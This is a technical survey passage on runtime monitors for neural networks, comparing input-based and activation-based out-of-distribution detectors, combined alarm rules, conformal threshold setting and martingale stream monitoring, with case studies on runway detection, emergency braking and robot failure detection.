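A monitor that reads inputs misses different failures from one that reads activations. The table shows what happens in the four possible cases if each monitor works as intended.

| | Typical activations | Unusual activations |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat". Neither monitor raises an alarm. | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labelled "ship", with activations unlike those of most ships. Only the activation monitor raises an alarm. |
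| Unfamiliar input | A dog, labelled "cat" by a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Only the input monitor raises an alarm. | A handwritten digit shown to an ImageNet classifier. Both monitors raise an alarm. |

A noisy photograph that the network labels correctly can produce the same alarms as the dog, because the later layers have often removed the effect of the noise. The alarms alone therefore don't distinguish an unfamiliar input that the network handles correctly from one whose unfamiliar features it fails to detect. Some errors also produce no alarm from either monitor, the same result as for the ordinary cat. For example, combining the monitors would not catch the frog's wrong label if its activations closely resembled a ship's.

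### The case against activations alone

Li and colleagues argue that monitors built on a classifier's activations or outputs don't directly test whether an input is unlike the training data, because the classifier is trained only to separate the classes it knows. Their network classified aeroplanes, cats and trucks with about 95% accuracy, but its activations barely distinguished dogs from images of those three classes.

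To find out how much information the activations contain, one group of researchers trained an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet classifiers. Each oracle is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar activations, which no real monitor would have. The researchers call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% the irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes that are not in ImageNet, this error was over 5% even for a very large transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is a little strong, because the oracle was linear and used only the last hidden layer. A non-linear oracle that also used earlier layers might do better.

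The Mahalanobis distance does worse than the oracle partly because it adds up deviations in every direction, including many irrelevant ones. Suppose a layer has 768 activations with a Gaussian distribution, and an unfamiliar input differs from normal ones by five standard deviations in a single direction. The squared distance of normal inputs averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. The unfamiliar input's deviation adds only 25, which is less than one standard deviation of the squared distance. If the distance used just 32 directions, including the one in which the input differs, the average would be 32 and the standard deviation 8, so the same 25 would be about three standard deviations and easier to detect.

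Li and colleagues measured the size of this effect by using the unfamiliar images to choose directions. They computed the main directions of variation in familiar and unfamiliar activations together, then kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the highest AUROC. This improved the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best directions depend on what is unfamiliar, so engineers who don't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect can't choose them in advance. For one transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the monitor worse at detecting textures and nature photographs.

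Adding the network's outputs does not solve the problem. The network computes them from the last hidden layer, so they cannot contain information that this layer has lost. They also mix up two kinds of doubt. A photograph that shows several objects may leave the network unsure which label to choose, even though it comes from the same distribution as the training data. Scores based on the outputs separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. (For a monitor meant to catch errors, this kind of doubt is still useful, because the network may well choose the wrong label.)

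Li and colleagues also tested hybrids of the two. One rescales the Mahalanobis distance and a score based on the top softmax probability, then adds them. It helped some networks detect textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, the more elaborate hybrid described above, did not consistently beat the simple scores either. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same activations, neither part of a hybrid can distinguish them.

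Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps only if the examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that appear later. In one test, a network was trained to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It handled bottles and cans well, because they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the two known classes. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give uncertain predictions for a broad collection of other images. This improved the detection of most new classes but lowered the network's accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%.

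These results show that a monitor limited to activations will miss some unfamiliar inputs. Such monitors are still useful, since the best ones described above detect many kinds of unfamiliar images with an AUROC of over 95%. A separate model of the inputs will not necessarily catch what they miss. Likelihood has the problems described earlier, and Li and colleagues found that a modern image generator, the Diffusion Transformer, can fail badly at detecting unfamiliar images when its training loss is used as the alarm score.

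### The case against inputs alone

An input monitor does not measure how well the network performs, so it also rejects correct answers. A perfect OOD detector would have rejected all the brightened CIFAR-10 photographs described earlier, including the 37.9% that the network still labelled correctly. Li and colleagues add that engineers design networks to ignore harmless changes. A hospital that buys a new scanner would usually prefer a network that works on the new images to a monitor that flags them all.

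Activations can also be more informative than the data. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares the two for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. On airline tasks, a detector that read the final layer's activations had an AUROC of 78.3%, against 69.4% for one that used an embedding of the text. In robotics, according to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), the activations of the robot's control network can signal a failure before it is visible in the scene. However, engineers must refit such a monitor for each new network, whereas one that only watches the robot from outside works with any network.

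### Predicting errors from both

One way to use both kinds of information is to train a second model to predict the monitored network's errors. *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty* (Ramalho and Miranda, 2019) describes an early example for an ImageNet classifier. The monitor stores the last hidden layer's activations for all 1.2 million training images and finds the ten stored vectors nearest to a new image's activations, to estimate how densely the training data fill that part of the activation space. A small network uses these neighbours, whether each one's true label matches the prediction, and the top softmax probability to estimate the probability that the prediction is wrong. Ramalho and Miranda trained this small network on the classifier's mistakes on its own training images, so they needed no unfamiliar data.

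The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors on familiar images and for detecting images of unknown classes.

| Alarm score | Errors | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 84.4% | 81.8% |
| Distance to neighbours | 77.2% | 81.6% |
| Agreement with neighbours' labels | 81.8% | 82.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.6% | 83.5% |
| Error predictor | 86.2% | 84.6% |

The top probability was the best single score for detecting errors, and the Mahalanobis distance was the best for detecting unknown classes. The error predictor beat both, but only by one or two points. It also gets its information about the training data through the network's activations, so an image of a dog whose activations lie among those of cats would still go undetected.

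Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, used the raw input instead. A Gaussian process predicts a value for a new case from similar earlier cases and also estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Here, the value for training case i is the residual

r_i = c_i − p_i,

where p_i is the network's top probability and c_i is 1 if the network was right and 0 if it was wrong. The similarity between two cases is the sum of the similarity of their inputs and the similarity of their output probabilities:

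k(i, j) = k_in(x_i, x_j) + k_out(q_i, q_j).

Suppose the network gives a label a probability of 95%, but was right on only 70% of similar training cases where it gave about the same probability. The predicted residual is then about −0.25, which lowers the confidence to 70%. If the input resembles no training case, the estimate becomes more uncertain, which can help show that the problem is an unfamiliar input. Qiu and Miikkulainen report good results on 125 small datasets and two image tasks. But for photographs, similarity between raw pixels is a poor measure of similarity of content.

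*Coloring the Black Box* (2019) uses an auto-encoder to compress a classifier's hidden activations and an estimator to predict the size of the classifier's error from the latent vector.

### Putting both in one space

In 2023, Jiang, Ge and colleagues, in *READ*, combined an auto-encoder trained on images with a separate classifier. Their monitor rebuilds the image x as x̂ and passes both through the classifier, which produces the activations a and â. The alarm score is

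s(x) = min_c D²(a, μ_c) + λ D²(a, â),

where D is the Mahalanobis distance and μ_c is the mean for class c. The first term measures how far the activations are from the nearest class. The second is a reconstruction error that counts only the differences to which the classifier responds, so a small object that matters to the classifier can outweigh a large patch of sky that does not.

Jiang and colleagues found that the auto-encoder rebuilt simple unfamiliar images, such as house numbers, better than familiar ones. They therefore set λ to 1 for images that compress unusually well or badly, and to 0.5 for the rest. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, the method lowered the average FPR95 by up to 9.8% compared with the best earlier method. The method would probably still miss the dog, because if the auto-encoder turned it into something like a cat, a classifier that cannot tell the two apart would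 produce nearly the same activations for both images, and the second term would be small.

*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proposes rebuilding features layer by layer instead of pixels. A very short latent vector helps to exclude unfamiliar inputs but keeps too little information to rebuild an image. Recovering only what each layer of the encoder has lost is easier.

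Few systems train a single model on inputs and activations together. Gasimov's normalizing flow for traffic signs, described above, is one, and adding activations to the pixels helped it in just over half of the comparisons. *Variational Encoder-based Reliable Classification* (Bhushan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) comes close, with a variational auto-encoder and a classifier that share an encoder. Training adds a classification loss, weighted by 50, to the usual auto-encoder loss, so the latent vector of 16 numbers has to be good enough both to rebuild the image and to classify it.

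Their monitor accepts a prediction only if the nearest training images in the latent space all have the predicted label and the reconstruction error is low. If some neighbours have the label but one of these conditions fails, the monitor reports "I may know". If none of them has it, the monitor reports "I don't know". The table shows how the checks performed separately and together on handwritten digits, both unaltered and altered by an adversarial attack.

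| Check | Ordinary digits accepted | Attacked digits accepted | Accuracy on accepted attacked digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 90.9% | 60.0% | 5.4% |
| Neighbours | 93.0% | 43.7% | 18.2% |
| Reconstruction | 98.1% | 18.6% | 48.4% |
| Neighbours and reconstruction | 92.1% | 7.1% | 79.9% |

The two checks complement each other here. On traffic signs, the combined monitor rejected a much larger share of ordinary images. It accepted only 57.3% of them, although the classifier was right on 97.7% of them. It still accepted 6.7% of the attacked signs, and the classifier got all of these wrong. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so an attacker who knew about the monitor might do better.

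### Multiplying the probabilities

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue that a full account of uncertainty needs the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

The first factor is the density of the input, and the second is the probability of the label given that input. Classifiers provide only the second. A common way to improve that estimate is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. But Aldomà and colleagues show that, with M equally weighted networks, disagreement can add at most log M to the entropy of the combined prediction. For five networks the limit is 1.61 nats, however unfamiliar the input. The networks may also all make the same confident mistake, and then they don't disagree.

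One experiment tested this combination with five CIFAR-10 classifiers on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% house numbers. Images were removed in order of their alarm scores, and accuracy was measured on the rest. Multiplying the top probability by the input density substantially improved the result. However, the experiment used what was described as the true density, which is not available in operation, so it shows how much a perfect input model could help rather than how well a real monitor would work.

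With a real density model, the likelihood paradox described above could easily make the product worse than the top probability alone. The two factors also differ greatly in scale. With ten classes, the top probability is at least 10%, so its logarithm varies by no more than 2.3. The log density of a small colour image can vary by hundreds or thousands, so it would almost entirely determine the score. A working monitor would have to rescale the two parts, as the simple hybrid by Li and colleagues does.

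Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that input densities are hard to learn, and note that a joint score does not show what caused a problem. An operator might respond differently to a dirty camera than to an ambiguous object, but the joint score could be the same for both.

### Combining alarms

Separate alarms keep this information. The system can reject a case if either monitor raises an alarm, or only if both do. Suppose two independent monitors each catch 60% of failures and give false alarms on 5% of normal cases. The "either" rule catches 84% of failures and gives false alarms on 9.75% of normal cases, while the "both" rule catches 36% of failures and gives false alarms on 0.25% of normal cases. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) concludes that the "either" rule helps when the monitors miss different failures, and the "both" rule helps when they give false alarms on different cases.

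*ReAP* (2026) provides counts for two robot-control networks, OpenVLA and π0, each tested in 150 runs. It has two monitors, a detector that recognises failures in the current scene and a predictor that uses the robot's actions as well as the scene to estimate the risk of a future failure.

| Alarm rule | OpenVLA: failures caught (of 75) | OpenVLA: false alarms (of 75) | π0: failures caught (of 60) | π0: false alarms (of 90) |
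|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 45 | 14 | 47 | 2 |
| Predictor alone | 58 | 13 | 42 | 2 |
| Either | 62 | 21 | 51 | 3 |
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |

For π0, using both monitors with the "either" rule caught four more failures than the better monitor alone and raised one more false alarm. For OpenVLA, it also caught four more failures but raised eight more false alarms. Whether the second monitor is worth having therefore depends on the network being monitored.

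*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that, of 1,002 deliberately inserted failures, 330 were caught by exactly one of two detectors. A learned combination of their scores had an average AUROC of 82.6%, against 80.2% and 80.7% for the detectors alone. But on seven of the eight datasets, the combination was no better than whichever detector worked best on that dataset. It mainly protects against relying on the wrong detector when conditions are unknown.

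### Three monitors for a runway camera

Engineers can also arrange monitors in series, so that each checks only the inputs the previous ones accepted. This is equivalent to the "either" rule but saves computation, because the network doesn't process inputs that an earlier monitor rejects. Safety engineers have long wanted monitors that use several sources of information. Hodge and colleagues list sensor data, context, data flow, the model itself and its outputs. In 2022, He, Schumann and Yu designed a monitor for a taxiing aircraft in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*. It can read the aircraft's signals, trusted external data and the network's outputs or internal values, and can switch to a fallback, but they did not measure what combining these sources adds.

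Dario and colleagues did measure this, for their runway-finding network. They used three measures that Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, had defined for any monitored system. Let S be the expected future safety of the system and M its expected progress with its task. With f for the network, m for the monitor and f* for a network that is always right, the averages over all inputs are:

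- safety gain: SG = E[S(f, m) − S(f)]
- residual hazard: RH = E[S(f*) − S(f, m)]
- availability cost: AC = E[M(f) − M(f, m)]

Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost to alarms. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to E[S(f*) − S(f)], the hazard without a monitor.

Dario and colleagues simplified these definitions to shares of all test images. Safety gain is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer. Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts its answer. Availability cost is the share on which the network is right but the monitor rejects its answer. This version treats all errors as equally dangerous and all rejections as safe, although breaking off a landing close to the ground has its own risks, which the general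 definitions can include.

The network was a small version of the object detector YOLOv5, trained on 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Dario and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the detector marked the runway and nothing else, and the area shared by the predicted and true rectangles was at least 70% of the area they covered together. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

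The first of the three monitors compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach. The input monitor computes four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects the image if any is extreme compared with the training images. The internal monitor draws boxes around the activations that produced correct detections in training, and rejects detections whose activations fall outside those boxes.

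| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Conditions and input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Conditions and internal | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| Input and internal | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

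Together, the monitors cut the hazard almost in half, from 0.202 to 0.105. The gains of the separate monitors add up to 0.127, not far above the combined gain of 0.097, so most of the errors they caught were different ones, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other. The availability cost was 0.311, which means the system rejected about 39% of the images on which the detector was right.

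Much of the gain comes from rejecting so many images. Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8% of the test set. Rejecting the same number at random would have given a safety gain of 0.082, not far below the actual 0.097. The error rate among accepted images was still 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without monitors. The internal monitor was the most selective, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have, while the other two were only slightly better than chance.

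In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the images with brightness, fog, two kinds of blur and random noise. The position and attitude data did not change, so the team tested only the input and internal monitors. The table gives some results, again as shares of all images.

| Alteration | Detector wrong | Input: errors caught | Input: correct answers rejected | Internal: errors caught | Internal: correct answers rejected |
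|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong brightness | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
| Medium fog | 0.261 | 0.199 | 0.587 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Light noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Strong noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

Under strong noise, the input monitor caught every error because it rejected every image. That is sensible when the detector is wrong on four images out of five. But it also rejected almost every image with light noise, on which the detector was right about two-thirds of the time. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare.

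The internal monitor caught only 6% of the errors under strong noise, while rejecting 46% of the correct answers. One likely reason is that its boxes describe the activations behind each detection, so it has nothing to check if noise hides the runway and the detector finds nothing. Frosted blur is a problem for both monitors, probably because it leaves most of the four image properties nearly unchanged. Together they caught errors on 11.2% of all images, but rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught slightly more.

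The input monitor used four hand-chosen properties, and the internal monitor used boxes. Neither used an auto-encoder or a normalizing flow, so the experiment supports combining monitors but not any particular embedding. An input monitor that learned what runways look like might reject fewer harmless images. Dario and colleagues say the combined system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They did not compare the combination with a single monitor set to reject equally many images, so it is unclear how much of the benefit a stricter internal monitor could have achieved alone.

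## How is the alarm threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

A monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold τ. If τ is too high, the monitor misses failures, but if τ is too low, it raises so many false alarms that people ignore it. Conformal prediction sets τ from held-out normal cases so that the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen level α. It works with any alarm score, including reconstruction errors, distances and densities.

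### Ranking a new score among normal ones

Engineers first set aside some normal cases that they did not use to train the monitor. This is the calibration set. They run the monitor on these n cases and store the scores. When a new case arrives with score s, the monitor counts how many calibration scores are at least as high and computes a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1).

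If 2 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, then p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. With α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm because p ≤ α. Engineers can also compute the threshold τ in advance. At this α, an alarm requires that at most four calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, so τ is the 95th smallest of the 99.

The guarantee holds because a normal new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. This requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, whether or not the distribution is Gaussian. The 1 added to the count represents the new case itself. Without it, a score above all 99 others would get a p-value of 0, even though a normal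 case has a 1% chance of scoring that high.

With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% false-alarm rate needs at least 19 cases and a 1% rate needs at least 99.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the bound holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, about 9% of calibration sets give a true rate above 8%. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that the bound holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, but the monitor may then catch fewer abnormal cases.

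### What the threshold leaves open

The bound covers only normal cases. A monitor that assigned random scores would satisfy it, flagging 5% of normal cases and 5% of failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a guarantee about catching failures would require calibrating on failed runs as well as successful ones.

The chance that something is wrong depends partly on how common failures are, so a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean that it is 97%. If 10 cases in 10,000 are failures and the monitor catches all of them, then at a false-alarm rate of 5% it also flags about 500 normal cases. Only about one alarm in 50 is then for a real failure.

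A conformal monitor's usefulness depends on the embedding used to compute its score. In *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020) tested the last hidden layer of ordinary classifiers, a year before they compared distance-trained embeddings. This monitor also kept every label whose p-value exceeded ε and raised an alarm if more than one remained. It is guaranteed to rule out the true label in at most a share ε of cases. For one picture of a left-turn sign, four labels remained at ε = 0.1%, two at 1% and only the correct one at 2%.

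The table shows their results on traffic signs and on the wall-following robot, at a target error rate of 1%.

| Score | Signs: errors | Signs: several labels left | Robot: errors | Robot: several labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer, nearest neighbours | 1.1% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 63.0% |
| Hidden layer, class centres | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 93.9% |
| Output probabilities | 0.9% | 7.1% | 0.7% | 58.6% |
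| Raw input, nearest neighbours | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 72.2% |

The error rate is close to or below the target in every case, but the share of inputs that trigger an alarm ranges from 3.5% to 100%. The robot's classifier was right on only 86.8% of test inputs, so the monitor could reach a 1% error rate only by raising an alarm on most inputs.

*p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) combines p-values from every hidden layer. These come from statistical tests of whether an input is closer to one class than to another. A small p-value is evidence for a class, and the system rejects the input unless the combined p-value is small enough. Because the layers depend on each other, the method averages their p-values and doubles the result, which is valid under any dependence but cautious. For example, two layers with p-values of 0.02 and 0.04 give a combined 0.06, so the system would reject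 the input at the 5% level even though either layer alone would have been enough to accept it.

### Video frames and slow drift

At a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame, a camera that takes 20 frames a second would produce one false alarm a second on average. The alarms would also come in bursts, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. In a driving simulation in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020), an auto-encoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, and the p-values stayed low until the car had passed it. Consecutive frames like these are not exchangeable with calibration frames from many different drives.

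Slow drift also breaks the assumption. Suppose normal scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms. If dirt on the lens raises the mean to 0.5, the rate rises to 13%, and at a mean of 1 it is 26%, even if the monitored network still works perfectly. Adding recent cases to the calibration set creates the opposite problem, missed alarms. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that cases from after the shift enter the calibration set and make later ones look typical.

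A monitor can pool evidence over time instead of judging each frame alone. One method treats the p-values as a series of bets. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by εp^(ε−1) after each p-value, so after N cases the stake is

M = ∏ᵢ ε pᵢ^(ε−1).

Here ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how boldly to bet. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise a stake of 1 to 125. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the factor averages 1 and the bet is fair. Such a stake is called a martingale, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) uses this to limit the chance of any false alarm in an entire stream to 1%. These martingales test exchangeability itself, as *WATCH*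 (2025) explains, so they can reveal the drift that would invalidate a threshold for single cases. They don't show whether the drift has caused the network to make errors.

Cai and Koutsoukos used such martingales to monitor an emergency-braking system in simulation. A network used camera images to estimate the distance to a stopped car, and a controller applied the brakes. They trained the network and the monitors on 8,160 images with light rain and calibrated the monitors on another 2,040. One monitor used a variational auto-encoder to reconstruct each frame several times from different random latent vectors, and pooled the p-values of the reconstruction errors. The other used a network trained to map normal images close to a fixed point. It scored each frame by the squared distance between the network's output and that point, and pooled the p-values of the last 5, 10 or 20 frames.

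The monitors gave false alarms in at most two of 108 drives with light rain, depending on their settings. They caught all 92 drives in which the rain became heavier than in training. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1 second. A car at 95 km/h travels up to 26 metres in that time. In one of these 92 drives, without intervention, the distance estimate was off by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

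These are good results, but the formal bound doesn't apply to either monitor. The auto-encoder's p-values for one frame aren't independent, because they all become small if the frame is unusual. For the other monitor, Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that p-values from consecutive frames may not be independent. They chose the alarm thresholds by searching for settings with a short detection delay. The auto-encoder was also too slow to process every frame, since rebuilding a frame 20 times took 75 milliseconds and a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds. The second monitor took about 2 milliseconds.

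They also painted lines on the road to mislead a self-driving network. The monitors detected the attack in all 105 drives, although only 69 ended in a crash. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a presentation on this line of work, Koutsoukos proposes weighting the reconstruction error by how much each part of the image affects the network's output. The presentation also reports an AUROC of about 85% for a combined monitor that had to detect people in airport images after training only on aeroplanes and ground vehicles.

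### Repairs for streams

Comparing all new cases with one calibration set makes their p-values dependent, even if the cases are independent, because an unlucky set affects every comparison. This dependence can raise the false-alarm rate of Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values. Bates and colleagues show that a Fisher's-method test designed for 5% false alarms has a rate of 20.5% when both sets are large and there are three times as many new cases as calibration cases. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) therefore presents its martingale's false-alarm rates as measurements over the periods tested and gives no proven bound for longer periods.

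*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) restores such a bound by betting on the ranks of new scores with odds that account for the dependence. Dependence between the scores themselves is harder to remove. According to *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), dependence between forecast errors can carry over to the scores in monitors of forecasting models, and overlapping forecasts can amplify it.

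Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption of exchangeability and corrects the error level as it goes. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use it to predict collisions of small racing cars. Their monitor predicts how the car will move and puts a range around the predicted safety margin. After each step it updates the error level:

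δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t),

where δ is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and e_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. Each error lowers δ_t and so widens the next range. Over T steps, the average error rate differs from δ by at most (max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ)/(Tγ), whatever the data. With δ₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, this is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps and about 1 point after 10,000. The guarantee therefore says little about a short emergency. It also requires the monitor to learn the true value soon afterwards, which is possible for a car's position but usually not for the correct label of an image.

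Lin and colleagues watch for collisions directly because unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a moving cart, they changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. For many settings, the movements were very different from those in training, but the controller still kept the pole upright.

### FAIL-Detect

Calibrating on whole runs avoids the problem of correlated frames. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this in FAIL-Detect, a monitor for robots that learned a task from human demonstrations. The robot's control network, or policy, takes in camera images and the robot's state and plans a short sequence of actions. The robot carries out the first few, and then the policy plans again. Xu and colleagues train the monitor only on successful runs, because even a simple task can go wrong in many ways. One policy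 that had to put a square nut on a peg sometimes failed to pick up the nut, dropped it on the way or left it tilted.

The monitor works on the observation vector O, which combines the policy's visual features with the robot's state. Flow matching trains a network f to move observations towards random noise. For each new observation, the monitor takes a single step and uses the squared length of the resulting noise vector as its score:

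s = ‖O + f(O, 0)‖².

Xu and colleagues reason that a familiar observation maps to ordinary Gaussian noise and an unfamiliar one to a longer vector. Using the vector's length as the score avoids the part of the density formula that is hard to compute in high dimensions. But their reasoning doesn't quite hold when the path from observation to noise is covered in a single step. At the start of the path the network receives the observation but not the noise, which averages zero, so its best prediction is −O. A perfectly trained network would then give every normal observation a score of 0. In practice the score probably behaves more like a reconstruction error than a likelihood.

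The threshold varies over the task because normal scores do too. Suppose normal scores are around 10 while the arm moves freely and around 40 when the gripper closes. A constant threshold would have to be above 40, so it would miss a suspicious score of 30 during free movement. To build a varying threshold, Xu and colleagues divide the successful calibration runs into two groups. They use the first group to calculate the mean score and a measure of normal variation at each moment. For each run in the second group, they find the moment when its score rises furthest above the mean, relative to that variation. They then use these largest rises to set the threshold so that 95% of the runs in the second group stay below it throughout.

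Each run in the second group contributes one number, so the frames within a run can be correlated in any way. Only the runs need to be exchangeable. If they are, a new successful run has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm at any point during the run. In simulation, 523 to 693 runs set the height of the threshold for the flow-matching policies. The real-robot experiments used only 12 to 23 runs, and five of the eight settings had fewer than the 19 needed for a strict 5% guarantee.

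The four simulated tasks were placing a nut, moving a can, assembling a frame and passing a hammer between two arms. Xu and colleagues created unfamiliar conditions by raising the camera 10 centimetres during the run. In the hardware tests, a two-armed robot folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. In some runs, a person pulled at the towel. In others, the towel started crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula, or the robot had to wipe the spill with a towel of a new colour.

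The two baselines were STAC, which samples 256 plans at each step and checks whether they agree with the previous ones, and PCA-kmeans, which measures the distance from an observation to the nearest of 64 clusters of training observations. Xu and colleagues also tried several other learned scores within FAIL-Detect. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. Guessing gives 50%.

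With the best FAIL-Detect score in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. An engineer who had to choose one score in advance would do somewhat worse. The flow score was the most reliable choice. With flow-matching policies in simulation, it came first in 9 or 10 of 16 accuracy comparisons (the paper gives both figures), while STAC came first in four and PCA-kmeans in none. On hardware, the flow score came first in 7 of 12. It took 0.04 seconds per step for the nut task. STAC took 1.45 seconds, which was too slow to test on the real robots.

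The flow score was among the three fastest to raise an alarm in seven of eight simulated settings. Alarms often coincided with visible events, such as the nut slipping from the gripper. STAC usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have ended. In the nut task, for example, its alarms came at step 352, while successful runs took 151 steps on average. With a time-varying threshold, STAC's alarms in that task came at step 119. The new threshold made STAC faster in all eight settings and more accurate in five, so some of FAIL-Detect's advantage comes from the threshold.

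Thresholds calibrated under familiar conditions were adequate when the camera was raised in simulation, but not when conditions changed for the real robots. When the towel started crumpled or had a new colour, most of the scores flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones, which were slower and jerkier than under familiar conditions. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but engineers can do that only after they know what has changed. Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

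### Adding the planned actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, October 2025) introduced FIPER, which raises an alarm only if two signals are high together. One signal measures how unfamiliar the observation is. A small network with fixed random weights transforms the policy's embedding of the observation, and a second network learns to predict the result on successful runs. The second network's prediction error tends to rise on unfamiliar observations.

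The second signal is the entropy of the planned actions. At each step FIPER samples many plans, sorts their positions into bins and measures how evenly they are spread. The entropy is 0.69 if half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, filling two bins, and 2.3 if the plans spread evenly over ten bins. The variance can be larger in the first case, even though the policy has two clear options there and none in the second. FIPER adds up each signal over a short window of recent steps because policies can often handle a brief disturbance.

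The table gives averages over five tasks, three simulated and two on real robots. The last column shows when the alarm went off in failed runs, as a share of the maximum run length.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 68% | 42% |
| FAIL-Detect's flow score | 69% | 35% |
| FIPER, observations only | 67% | 18% |
| FIPER, actions only | 74% | 25% |
| FIPER, both | 78% | 30% |

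Römer and colleagues prove that FIPER's combined alarm keeps the bound on false alarms, because it can't sound more often than either signal alone. The proof covers a single threshold for the whole run, but the version in the table calculates a separate threshold at each moment. That version caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. With a single threshold, accuracy was the same, but FIPER caught 72% of failures, flagged 16% of successful runs, and raised its alarms later, at 47% of the maximum run length.

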